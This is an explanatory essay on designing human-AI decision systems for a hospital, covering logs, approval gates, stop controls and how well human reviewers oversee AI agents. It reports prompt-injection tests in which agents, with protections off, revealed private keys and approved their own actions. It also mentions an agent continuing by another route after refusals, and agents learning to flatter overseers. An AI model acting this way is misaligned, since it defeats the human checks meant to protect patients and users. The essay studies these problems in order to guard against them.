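A program that estimates risk is only one part of a shared-decision system. The hospital also needs software that collects the doctor's first answers, assigns each patient to the right party and limits what an AI agent can do. A complete system has eight parts: a shared record of the case, an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, a model of the person, a component that assigns each case or stage, an interface for proposals and objections, a gate that holds actions until someone approves them, a stop control and a log.

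### One patient's path through the system

When the 67-year-old woman arrives with chest pain, a nurse enters her symptoms and her 14-hour flight in the shared record, which the doctor and the program can both read and add to. Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making* that designers should build such systems around representations that people and machines can both use. Their position paper reports no tests, but the need is easy to see. A program that reads only coded entries can't use a scribbled note about a swollen calf, and a doctor can't take in forty laboratory values at once.

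Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, compare an AI agent to a remote colleague who shares no physical surroundings with the team and depends on explicit signals. The chest-pain program can't see the woman's calf, so someone has to enter its condition. Each entry should also show who made it and where the information came from, in case a doctor needs to trace an error.

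The program recommends sending her home with 70 percent confidence, its usual level for patients who aren't routine. In the model of the doctor, the figures for patients who have recently had surgery or taken a long flight show that this doctor has been right about 85 percent of the time and the program about 60 percent. The assigning component applies a deferral rule to these figures and gives the decision to the doctor.

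The interface first asks for the doctor's own view, which is to admit the patient because she may have a blood clot in the lung. It then shows the program's recommendation and its reason, that the patient's heart tests are normal. The doctor objects that the program has left out the patient's swollen calf, and adds it as a new fact. The program then recommends admission. If the screen had offered only "accept" and "reject", the doctor could have overridden the program but could not have given it the missing fact.

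The doctor then tells an agent to arrange a scan and a blood thinner. The gate lets the agent reserve the scan, which is easy to cancel, but holds the order for the blood thinner until the doctor approves it. Meanwhile, the woman's daughter mentions a recent bleeding ulcer. The doctor presses the stop control, which cuts the agent off from the ordering system. The log records all this and, a month later, the woman's outcome.

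These parts can all be simple. The model of the doctor can be a table of counts, and the gate can be a list of orders that need a signature.

### What the log must contain

| Field | Entry for this patient | What the hospital can't measure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's view before advice | Admit, sure, 22:04 | The doctor's unaided accuracy and the effect of advice on it |
| Program's output and version | Send home, 70%, version 4.2 | The program's accuracy and calibration, and the effect of updates |
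| Final decision | Admit, 22:11 | The pair's accuracy and the number of overrides |
| Reason | Swollen calf, missing from the program's data | Whether overrides come from missing facts or different priorities |
| Later outcome | Scan found a clot | Whether anyone was right |

The log should keep the program's original output as well as the recalculated one, so that the program isn't credited with what the doctor noticed.

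A log that records everything except outcomes can be misleading, as the chest-pain figures show. For the selective doctor, it would record 250 initial disagreements, in which the doctor overrode the program 90 times and gave way 160 times. Another doctor could leave the same counts but be right in only 30 of the 90 overrides, compared with the selective doctor's 60. Working with the program, the selective doctor judges 880 patients correctly and the other doctor 820.

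If the log omits the doctor's first view, the hospital can see that 910 of the selective doctor's final decisions match the program's output. But it can't distinguish the 750 cases where the doctor agreed from the start from the 160 where the doctor switched to the program's answer. It can still work out that the pair beat the program by 30 patients, but not that the pair beat the unaided doctor by 80. If the log omits the program's output instead, the hospital can't discover that the deferential doctor and the program together do worse than the program alone.

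People are most likely to leave out the version number. In the update described earlier, the program improved from 850 correct answers to 880, while the pair fell from 860 to 825. Suppose a log covers 1,000 patients with each version but doesn't record which version was used. It will show the program at 86.5 percent and the pair at about 84. The hospital might conclude that its doctor had always made the program's results slightly worse, when the doctor had improved them until the update.

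Separate software should write the log, since an agent that reports on its own work can leave out its mistakes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed something similar in October 2026 in seven principles for companies that use advanced AI. He wants every meaningful action by a model to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", and audits that don't depend on the model under review (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Such a log can also serve as legal evidence.

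If the doctor needs 20 seconds per patient to log a first view and a reason, logging 1,000 patients adds about five and a half hours to the 67 hours spent judging them. Following up outcomes probably takes more work. A hospital that can't do this for everyone could follow up a random sample of all patients, rather than only those who come back.

### When to act, ask or wait

An agent that can book scans and change prescriptions often has to guess what the doctor wants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for such guesses in "mixed-initiative" systems, where either the person or the software can start an action. Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in the appointment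 for the user to check.

The rule compares the expected value of each option. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the person wants it and costs 20 if not, a question costs 1, and waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, the values are:

- Wait: 0
- Ask: 10p − 1
- Act: 10p − 20(1 − p)

The formula for asking assumes that the answer settles the matter, so the system acts only if the person wants it to.

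| Chance that the action is wanted | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −18.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | −5 |
| 80% | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 98% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

The system should wait when p is below 10 percent, ask when it is between 10 and 95 percent, and act when it is above 95 percent. Asking is better than waiting when 10p is greater than 1, and acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a mistake, 20(1 − p), is less than the loss of 1 from asking. If the system could not ask, it should act when p is above 67 percent.

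In general, if b is the benefit of a wanted action, c the harm of an unwanted one and q the burden of a question, the system should start asking when the probability that the action is wanted reaches q / b, and start acting without asking at 1 − q / c. A more harmful mistake raises only the second threshold. If wrongly dropping a medicine has a harm of 200 instead of 20, and q is 1, an agent should be more than 99.5 percent sure before dropping one without asking.

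The harm done by asking a question depends on what the person is doing. If the doctor is trying to restart someone's heart, an interruption might subtract 7 from the value of the outcome. With the original values for the action, asking is then never the best option, so the agent should act above 67 percent and otherwise wait. For the medicine, it should still ask between 70 and 96.5 percent. Horvitz similarly argues that unwanted actions do more harm when someone is concentrating on another task.

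The rule also depends on well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose an agent reports 96 percent for actions that doctors want only 80 percent of the time. It will act without asking and gain an average of 4 per decision, when asking would have gained 7. The log can show this fault if it includes the agent's probability and whether the doctor later reversed the action.

LookOut let its users set the values or the two thresholds themselves. It also adjusted how much of a task it attempted. If it couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before they wanted help. The time increased with the length of the message, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. Horvitz did not compare the rule with a simpler design, so the case for it depends on the mathematics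 and on whether people can put sensible values on the outcomes.

### FATE: advice for a prosecutor

Unlike LookOut, which handled a small task for one person, FATE, a decision-support system from the Dutch research organisation TNO, has to serve people with different roles and different rights to change it. *The FATE System Iterated* (de Boer, Vethman and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for criminal law, which followed one for diabetes. The system distinguishes between a researcher, who can adjust the shared model; a consultant, such as a prosecutor; and a subject, such as the defendant.

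A prosecutor enters the text of a case into FATE, which assigns it to a category, such as murder or manslaughter, and returns the five most similar past cases. It also shows which words would have to be removed to change the category. The prosecutor can reject the category and suggest another. FATE stores this preference in a model of that prosecutor and changes what it shows them in future. Researchers check the combined feedback from all prosecutors for signs of bias and decide whether to change the model for everyone. The prosecutor still constructs the argument and gives advice on the verdict.

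The tests covered parts of FATE and did not measure whether prosecutors made better decisions. One checked whether FATE returned violent precedents more often for men accused of non-violent crimes than for women accused of them. The shares were 3.0 percent for men and 4.1 percent for women, a difference that could be due to chance. Moving a case to another category, one of the two main ways users can correct the system, did not work as well as earlier research had suggested. De Boer and colleagues also had no labelled cases to check whether feedback improved the categories. FATE is therefore a useful example of how to divide the right to change a system, but the tests did not show that the division works.

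In *AI in training* (2024), TNO envisions a similar assistant for doctors. TNO requires it to be honest about uncertainty and able to explain to specialists and patients, at any time, what a recommendation is based on.

### Magentic-UI: shared plans and approved actions

FATE only gives advice, whereas Microsoft's Magentic-UI can act. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) present it as an open-source prototype for studying how people work with agents. A lead agent directs others that browse the web, write code and handle files. It can also assign steps to the user, whom it treats as another member of the team.

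Magentic-UI writes a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit and must accept before the agents start. While the agents work, the user can pause them, take over the web browser and hand it back. Afterwards, the user can save the steps as a plan for similar tasks. These saved plans are the system's only long-term memory. Users can read and correct them, which is harder to do with habits that a model has learned from users' behaviour.

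The gate sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them, using labels that developers give each type of action in advance. The user has to approve every file upload because uploads are always irreversible. Scrolling never is, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button could be either, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user.

Deciding when agents should ask for help was harder. Mozannar and colleagues point out that deferral rules for classification can be learned from correct answers, but there is no comparable data for learning when to interrupt a person. They tried the system out and settled on an instruction to ask only for clarification or after the other agents had failed.

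They tested the arrangement on 162 questions that require web searches, files or code, with another language model in the role of the user:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who knew how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

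The gain of 21.6 points is impressive for so few requests for help, but it did not come from help alone. The informed simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of tasks. It worked from solutions that people had written, and gave the answer away in up to 6 percent of the tasks that the agents finished. The comparison has no score for the simulated user alone, so it can't establish complementarity. Real people score about 92 percent on this set of questions, so working with 2025 models would have saved them work but not improved their answers.

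Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Four wanted a third option besides approving and refusing. One noticed that the agent had not taken ticket prices from an aquarium's official website and trusted the result anyway. The study was too short to test the system's memory.

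LookOut, FATE and Magentic-UI contain different parts of a complete system:

| Part | LookOut | FATE | Magentic-UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record | Email and calendar | Case text and categories | Plan and web browser |
| Model of the person | Scheduling habits and timing | Search and category preferences | Saved plans only |
| Who does what | Set by two thresholds | Set by the user's role | Set step by step by the lead agent |
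| Gate | User checks and saves the appointment | None needed, since it only advises | User approves the plan and irreversible actions |
| Log | Messages and the user's response times | User feedback | Conversations and actions |

None of them asks for the person's view before showing its own output, and none tracks outcomes, so the hospital could not use their logs to answer its questions.

### Stopping a task halfway

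Nadella, quoted by Constantin, says an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task", and he compares this control to an emergency brake. He also wants companies to treat AI models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. The limits on what a model can access should therefore be set outside the model.

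The security tests of Magentic-UI support this. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks, including fake update notices and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. None worked with the normal protections on, which included the gate, isolated software containers and a browser without the user's passwords. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions led the agents to reveal private keys, and even to log into Magentic-UI's control page and approve their own actions. A gate offers no protection if the agent can operate it, and neither does a stop button that only sends the agent a request to stop.

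Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. Suppose a doctor stops an agent that is replacing one blood thinner with another. If it has cancelled the old medicine but not yet ordered the new one, the patient has no protection against clots. If it has ordered the new one but not yet cancelled the old, the patient might get both and bleed. The ordering system should make both changes or neither. After a stop, the doctor also needs a list of what the agent has done, what it hasn't done and what can still be reversed. Four of the people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to go back to an earlier step, change it and continue from there.

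The hospital should decide who may press the pause button and test the button regularly during real tasks. A nurse who sees the wrong patient's name on an order should be able to pause the agent without finding the doctor first. If anyone could pause the agent but only a doctor could restart it, an unnecessary pause would do little harm and an unsafe restart would be unlikely.

### Memory, privacy and personal models

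The model of the doctor allows better assignments, but it is also a record of an employee's performance. It can show that the doctor makes more mistakes after midnight or overrides the program more often than colleagues. If managers use it for promotions, doctors have a reason to record safe first answers instead of honest ones, which would make the data unreliable for every other purpose.

One remedy is to store less. To estimate how often the doctor is right about surgical patients, the system needs only two numbers, such as 25 correct out of 30, and can delete the link between the doctor and each patient. But then nobody can later regroup the cases, for instance to check whether the doctor does worse with dialysis patients. The hospital could keep the full log for a limited time, under the control of people who don't manage the doctors, and keep only the counts after that.

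A separate model for each user would need more data than most users produce. After 30 patients, a doctor's score of 80 percent has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Pooling 20 such doctors reduces it to about 3 points, but hides the differences between them. As a compromise, FATE keeps preferences personal and lets only researchers change the shared model. The same principle would suit the hospital. A doctor may choose how the screen presents a risk, but a patient's estimated risk of a clot shouldn't depend on which doctor is using the system.

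Personal models can also reinforce users' habits. If FATE learns that one prosecutor tends to treat borderline cases as murder, it may show that prosecutor more murder precedents, and a defendant's treatment could then depend on which prosecutor ran the search. Researchers can look for this in the combined feedback, as long as they compare what different users see for the same case.

### Where the AI runs and how fast it answers

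A hospital that runs the program on its own computers keeps patients' data in the building and decides when to install a new version. A remote service can offer a larger model, but depends on the network connection and the provider. Many systems mix the two. Magentic-UI, for example, stores conversations and logs on the user's own machine, but sends the company that supplies the language model screenshots of the browser, including anything the user has typed into a web page. A hospital should therefore ask where each piece of data is processed, as well as where it is stored.

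Encryption is a third possibility. Some methods explain an AI's answer by showing a similar example from its training data, which could be a real patient's record. For the diabetes version of FATE, de Boer and colleagues developed a method that generates artificial patients, has the encrypted model classify them, and builds the explanation from them. This adds only seconds of delay. The method works with numbers and categories, but not yet with text such as doctors' notes.

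A delay of a few seconds matters less than it seems to, although delay was the main complaint about Magentic-UI, raised by eight of the 12 participants. An instant answer also has a drawback if the doctor reads it before thinking about the patient. The program can start calculating as soon as the record is complete and hold back its answer until the doctor has entered a first view. If the program needs 20 seconds and the doctor needs a minute, the doctor never waits. Alarms about immediate danger should still appear at once.

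An unusually long running time can also be a sign that an agent is going wrong. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed. The system could pause an agent that has been working for much longer than usual and ask the doctor to check it.

### When the AI is unavailable

One of Nadella's principles is that no important outcome should depend on only one model. The hospital's simplest fallback is for doctors to decide without AI. It could also keep a second program in reserve, but the doctors won't know its weaknesses, and their habits from the first program may mislead them.

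This works only if the doctor has enough time. Under the simple division of cases, losing the program raises the doctor's work on 1,000 patients from 47 hours to 67, because the doctor must also judge the routine patients. The number of correct decisions falls from 860 to 800 even if the doctor isn't rushed. If the program were down 2 percent of the time, there would be about one fewer correct decision per 1,000 patients on average, but all the harm would fall on the patients who arrive during an outage. The hospital therefore needs a list of doctors it can call in and a rule for which patients can safely wait.

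The system must also make its own failure obvious. Suppose the program puts a red mark beside patients who may have a clot. If it stops working and the marks disappear, a busy doctor may assume that no patient has a clot. The screen should say "not assessed" beside each patient until the program is running again. Similarly, if the model that judges uncertain actions is unavailable, the gate should hold those actions for a person to review.

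## Keeping the human check effective

The gate and the stop control protect patients only if somebody notices an error, and the doctor who helped make a decision is badly placed to notice what is wrong with it. Together, the selective doctor and the program still reach the wrong answer for 120 of the 1,000 patients. In each of those cases, the doctor settled on the wrong answer after seeing the program's advice, so asking the same doctor to look again would probably correct few of them. A colleague who reviewed only the doctor's overrides would miss 90 of the 120 errors, because in those cases the final decision matched the program's answer.

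### The partner inside and the reviewer outside

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify people's roles by what happens if they do nothing. If an agent can't order a blood thinner until the doctor signs, the doctor is a gate, and part of the decision. If the agent places the order by default and a pharmacist can cancel it, the pharmacist is a switch, and is outside the decision. These are adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on the ten-level scale of automation, even though the person's role is completely different. Baum and Laux argue that oversight is the role of the switch, because a person acting as a gate can approve actions out of routine without checking anything.

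A hospital needs a person to decide alongside the program when a case depends on what the patient wants or on a sign the program has no data on, such as a swollen calf. It needs a separate reviewer to check results across cases when the same mistake could affect many patients, since a single case seldom reveals a pattern. Deciding whether to admit patients with chest pain requires both, while appointment reminders need only a reviewer who looks at the weekly figures.

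On a night shift, the only doctor may have to fill both roles. To address this, Baum and Laux propose adding layers of oversight. The doctor watches individual decisions, someone else examines the overall pattern, and a third person checks that the hospital follows its own rules. The extra layers won't correct a mistake made that night, but they can stop the hospital from repeating it for months.

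Outside reviewers can lose their independence too. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that it has shaped their sense of which patients are in danger. That clinician may share the system's blind spots even when overriding it.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and derives four conditions for effective oversight from this. Reviewers must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own attention and actions, and want to do the job well. In a hospital, it helps to treat time and skill as separate conditions, which makes five in total.

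| Need | How a hospital might fail to meet it | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the program's summary but not the old scan | Decisions change when reviewers get the full record |
| Time | A doctor has 90 seconds for each discharge plan | Reviews take equally long for 3 changes and for 30 |
| Skill | The reviewer can't read a heart trace | The reviewer misses errors even with unlimited time |
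| Authority | A manager releases the orders that the reviewer refuses | Objections don't change what happens to patients |
| A reason to care | Nobody tells the reviewer what an objection achieved | Questions and comments become rarer over the months |

The person overseeing an AI can lack authority even if the screen has a "refuse" button. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option". Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores objections by default.

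Most of these signs have more than one explanation. Reviewers may ask fewer questions because they have stopped caring, they are short of time or the program has improved. The hospital can separate the causes by giving reviewers old cases with known errors and changing one condition at a time. If they catch more errors with twice the time, they were too rushed. If they catch more only when they see the full record, the normal screen leaves out something they need.

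### Bainbridge's ironies and automation bias

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines can make the human job harder. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The machine does the routine work, so the person gets little practice. The person is left with the cases the designers couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Psychologists had already warned in 1951 that watching machines is boring, and Bainbridge added that the problem grows as the machine improves.

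A reviewer who checks 200 cases a day sees 30 errors a day if the program is right about 85 percent of the time, but only one a week if it is right about 99.9 percent of the time. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Automation bias is the tendency to check a machine's output less than the risk justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The physicians may have shown this bias when their heart-sound program broke down. Accepting some advice unchecked can still be reasonable, since nobody has time to verify everything a reliable program produces. Bainbridge's problem is harder to fix, because even a reviewer without this bias loses practice and gets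 bored.

### Do AI agents wear their overseers down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build and use AI agents makes all this worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that users have to get work done with the agent and inspect it at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so users rely on shortcuts. Developers, for example, may assume that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging it.

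Training could then make the problem worse. An agent trained on approvals may learn to please its overseers, like a program rewarded whenever the doctor accepts its advice. It may write confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those, and people would then check its work even less carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy:

- **Friction at important moments.** Reviewers record their own view first, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
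- **Fewer and clearer decisions.** The agent works within fixed limits and presents related actions together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- **Monitoring of the reviewing.** The organisation tracks review times, overrides and requests for more information, and plants known errors.
- **Training.** Reviewers practise the underlying task without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
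- **Scheduling.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Separate roles.** Reviewers don't benefit from the output they approve, and have no targets that reward speed.

This position paper doesn't test the remedies. Breaks, rotation and planted errors look the most promising, because they still work after a reviewer's judgement has begun to slip, whereas a tired reviewer can answer a reflective question carelessly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer whose manager wants longer reviews can leave the screen open for longer.

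The evidence does not establish that oversight causes a lasting loss of ability. Some of the support comes from users' own accounts and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and studies of skill loss in colonoscopy have produced conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. There is some sign of adaptation, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the coding agent run without approving each step more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often, so they act as what Baum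 and Laux call switches rather than gates.

### What a high approval rate proves

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives an earlier figure of 93 percent. It also reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent.

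These figures don't show whether anyone is checking. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses 90 of the dangerous ones and 210 harmless ones. A careless reviewer refuses 300 at random, including about 3 of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97 percent of requests. A high approval rate does show that most reviews don't change what the agent does, so the hospital is using its reviewers' attention on requests they nearly always approve.

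A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. They may have become careless, or the code may have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit.

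Checking an AI agent's finished work carefully doesn't seem to make people careful about approving its actions. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

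Weak review is partly due to the approval requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a doctor who sees only "update medication list" can't tell what will change. The screen should show the list before and after, with the dropped medicine marked.

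Testing how carefully people check requests requires including some they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. When it appeared early in a session, about 17 percent refused it, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although testers who click through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

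An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Adding a person like these testers to the check would raise the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers may take less care in an artificial environment than with their own files. Anthropic also didn't say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in this study. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a long series of small approvals is a poor safeguard.

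People do object when the question deserves thought. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, though perhaps often because they want something different, not because the plan is unsafe. For the hospital's discharge agent, this suggests one careful review of the plan, separate approval for the few dangerous steps and automatic checks for the rest.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

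A reviewer with enough time and authority may still lose interest. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and commented on its behaviour.

The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. One said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

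They also didn't know what standard to apply. One tutor noticed having criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen design could have solved this, because someone responsible for the course had to decide how much help the assistant should give. A hospital has the same problem if it asks reviewers to flag "unsafe" discharges without saying how much risk it accepts.

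After two months, the researchers added five features to the tutors' software and changed the assistant's instructions once in response to the comments. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page for discussing odd cases with each other. This fits the argument in *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) that good oversight depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, since the assistant's instructions had changed only once in a whole term.

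The study had only eight participants, who used the new features for about three weeks, and it didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. It does show how the motivation to review can fade when reviewers never learn what happened next. If reviewers use the popular filter to choose the interesting cases, nobody checks the dull ones, so a hospital should let them choose some cases and assign them others at random.

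### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planting errors is the direct way to find out whether reviewers catch them. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians, who each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe, Epocrates reports. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics.

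Human review can work much better than that. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a case in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Because results vary so much, a hospital has to measure its own reviewers. A checklist can confirm that they have a stop button, but finding out whether they would press it in time requires the kind of empirical test discussed in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025).

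The hospital could run its test like this:

1. Collect real mistakes the program has made, and write new cases that resemble them. Include wrong facts, missing facts and bad recommendations, some obvious and some subtle.
2. Mix these cases into the reviewer's normal work at random, but keep them out of the live ordering system so that they can't affect a patient.
3. Record whether the reviewer catches each error, and how often the reviewer rejects correct cases.
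4. Tell the reviewer straight after each planted case that it was a test, and what the error was.
5. Decide beforehand what a poor result will lead to, such as a break, fewer cases or more training.

Step 3 includes correct cases because someone could catch every error by rejecting everything. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of the smaller errors and 55 percent of the largest, so a hospital that planted only glaring errors would overestimate how many errors its staff catch.

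If a reviewer checks 200 cases a day and 1 percent of them are planted, there are two planted errors a day. The number needed to estimate the catch rate, p, to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence is:

1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.10²

This is largest, at about 96, when p is 50 percent. At two a day, the test takes 48 working days, and a reviewer's attention could collapse and recover in that time.

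A hospital can detect a collapse in a reviewer's catch rate much sooner than it can measure the rate precisely. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80 percent of errors, and the hospital investigates any week in which the reviewer catches four or fewer of the ten planted errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 157 weeks. If the catch rate fell to 20 percent, the rule would detect the drop within a week 97 percent of the time.

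Planting errors in 5 percent of cases would shorten the full test to about ten working days. It would also change what the test measures, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. If 1 percent of cases already contain a real error, the share with any error rises from about 2 percent to 6 percent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer checked more of a draft when it knew that errors were more frequent, but didn't test people. A brief increase in planted errors would probably make ordinary reviewing look better than it is. A permanent increase would avoid this and may keep reviewers alert, but 5 percent of the cases they review would be fictitious.

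Pooling reviewers' results also saves time. Four reviewers who each see two planted errors a day will together see 96 in 12 days, but the pooled result shows only their average catch rate. If three of them catch 80 percent of the errors and the fourth catches 20 percent, the average is a respectable 65 percent, but patients whose cases go to the fourth reviewer have little protection.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. If they catch 60 percent of planted errors and find 30 real ones in the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed 20. With a margin of error of 10 percentage points on the catch rate, the number missed could be from 13 to 30. The estimate assumes that real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones.

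Secret tests can damage trust. Reviewers who feel tricked may put their effort into spotting the tests, and someone who suspects a test may not bother to report a real danger. The hospital should announce that it plants errors without revealing which cases contain them, and require reviewers to treat every error as real. As with the log of doctors' decisions, it should keep individual results from the reviewers' managers. If reviewers helped to write the planted cases for other departments, they might see the tests more as practice than as surveillance.

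### Judging an AI's own answers

Reviewers increasingly have to judge AI-written answers, such as a summary of a patient's history, and AI can help them do it. Researchers use the term "amplified oversight" for methods that use AI to strengthen people's supervision of AI, even on tasks the AI does better than they do.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate. They built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

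The AI rater judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. Paid human raters were right 75.1 percent of the time individually, and 80.6 percent when the researchers took the majority answer for each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the human majority. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

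The researchers then varied the help that people got with the difficult sentences, using different raters for each version.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
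| The verdict and its confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and the verdict | Better | Worse |
| Opposing arguments from the AI | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its confidence or its reasoning. Quotations without a verdict were the only help that significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences overall. The quotations saved raters the work of searching but left the judgement to them. A hospital could do the same by having the program list the relevant entries in the patient's record without its conclusion.

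With this help, the human majority was right about 84.5 percent of the difficult sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, raters working without help scored 82.7 percent, up from 75.1, and dividing the sentences between them and the AI gave an overall accuracy of 90.3 percent. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new ones.

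The extra accuracy took a lot of human work. The best arrangement used five or six human ratings for each of the 280 sentences, which came to more than 20 ratings for each additional correct answer. The estimates for newer models in the fact-checking study suggest that people would add even less to a stronger AI. Jain and colleagues still want to keep people involved, partly because an AI rater might one day deliberately mislead its supervisors, and partly because human values change and only people can say what they now want.

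A hospital can also have several AI systems check an answer before a person sees it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions of information from the papers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested fixed the problem.

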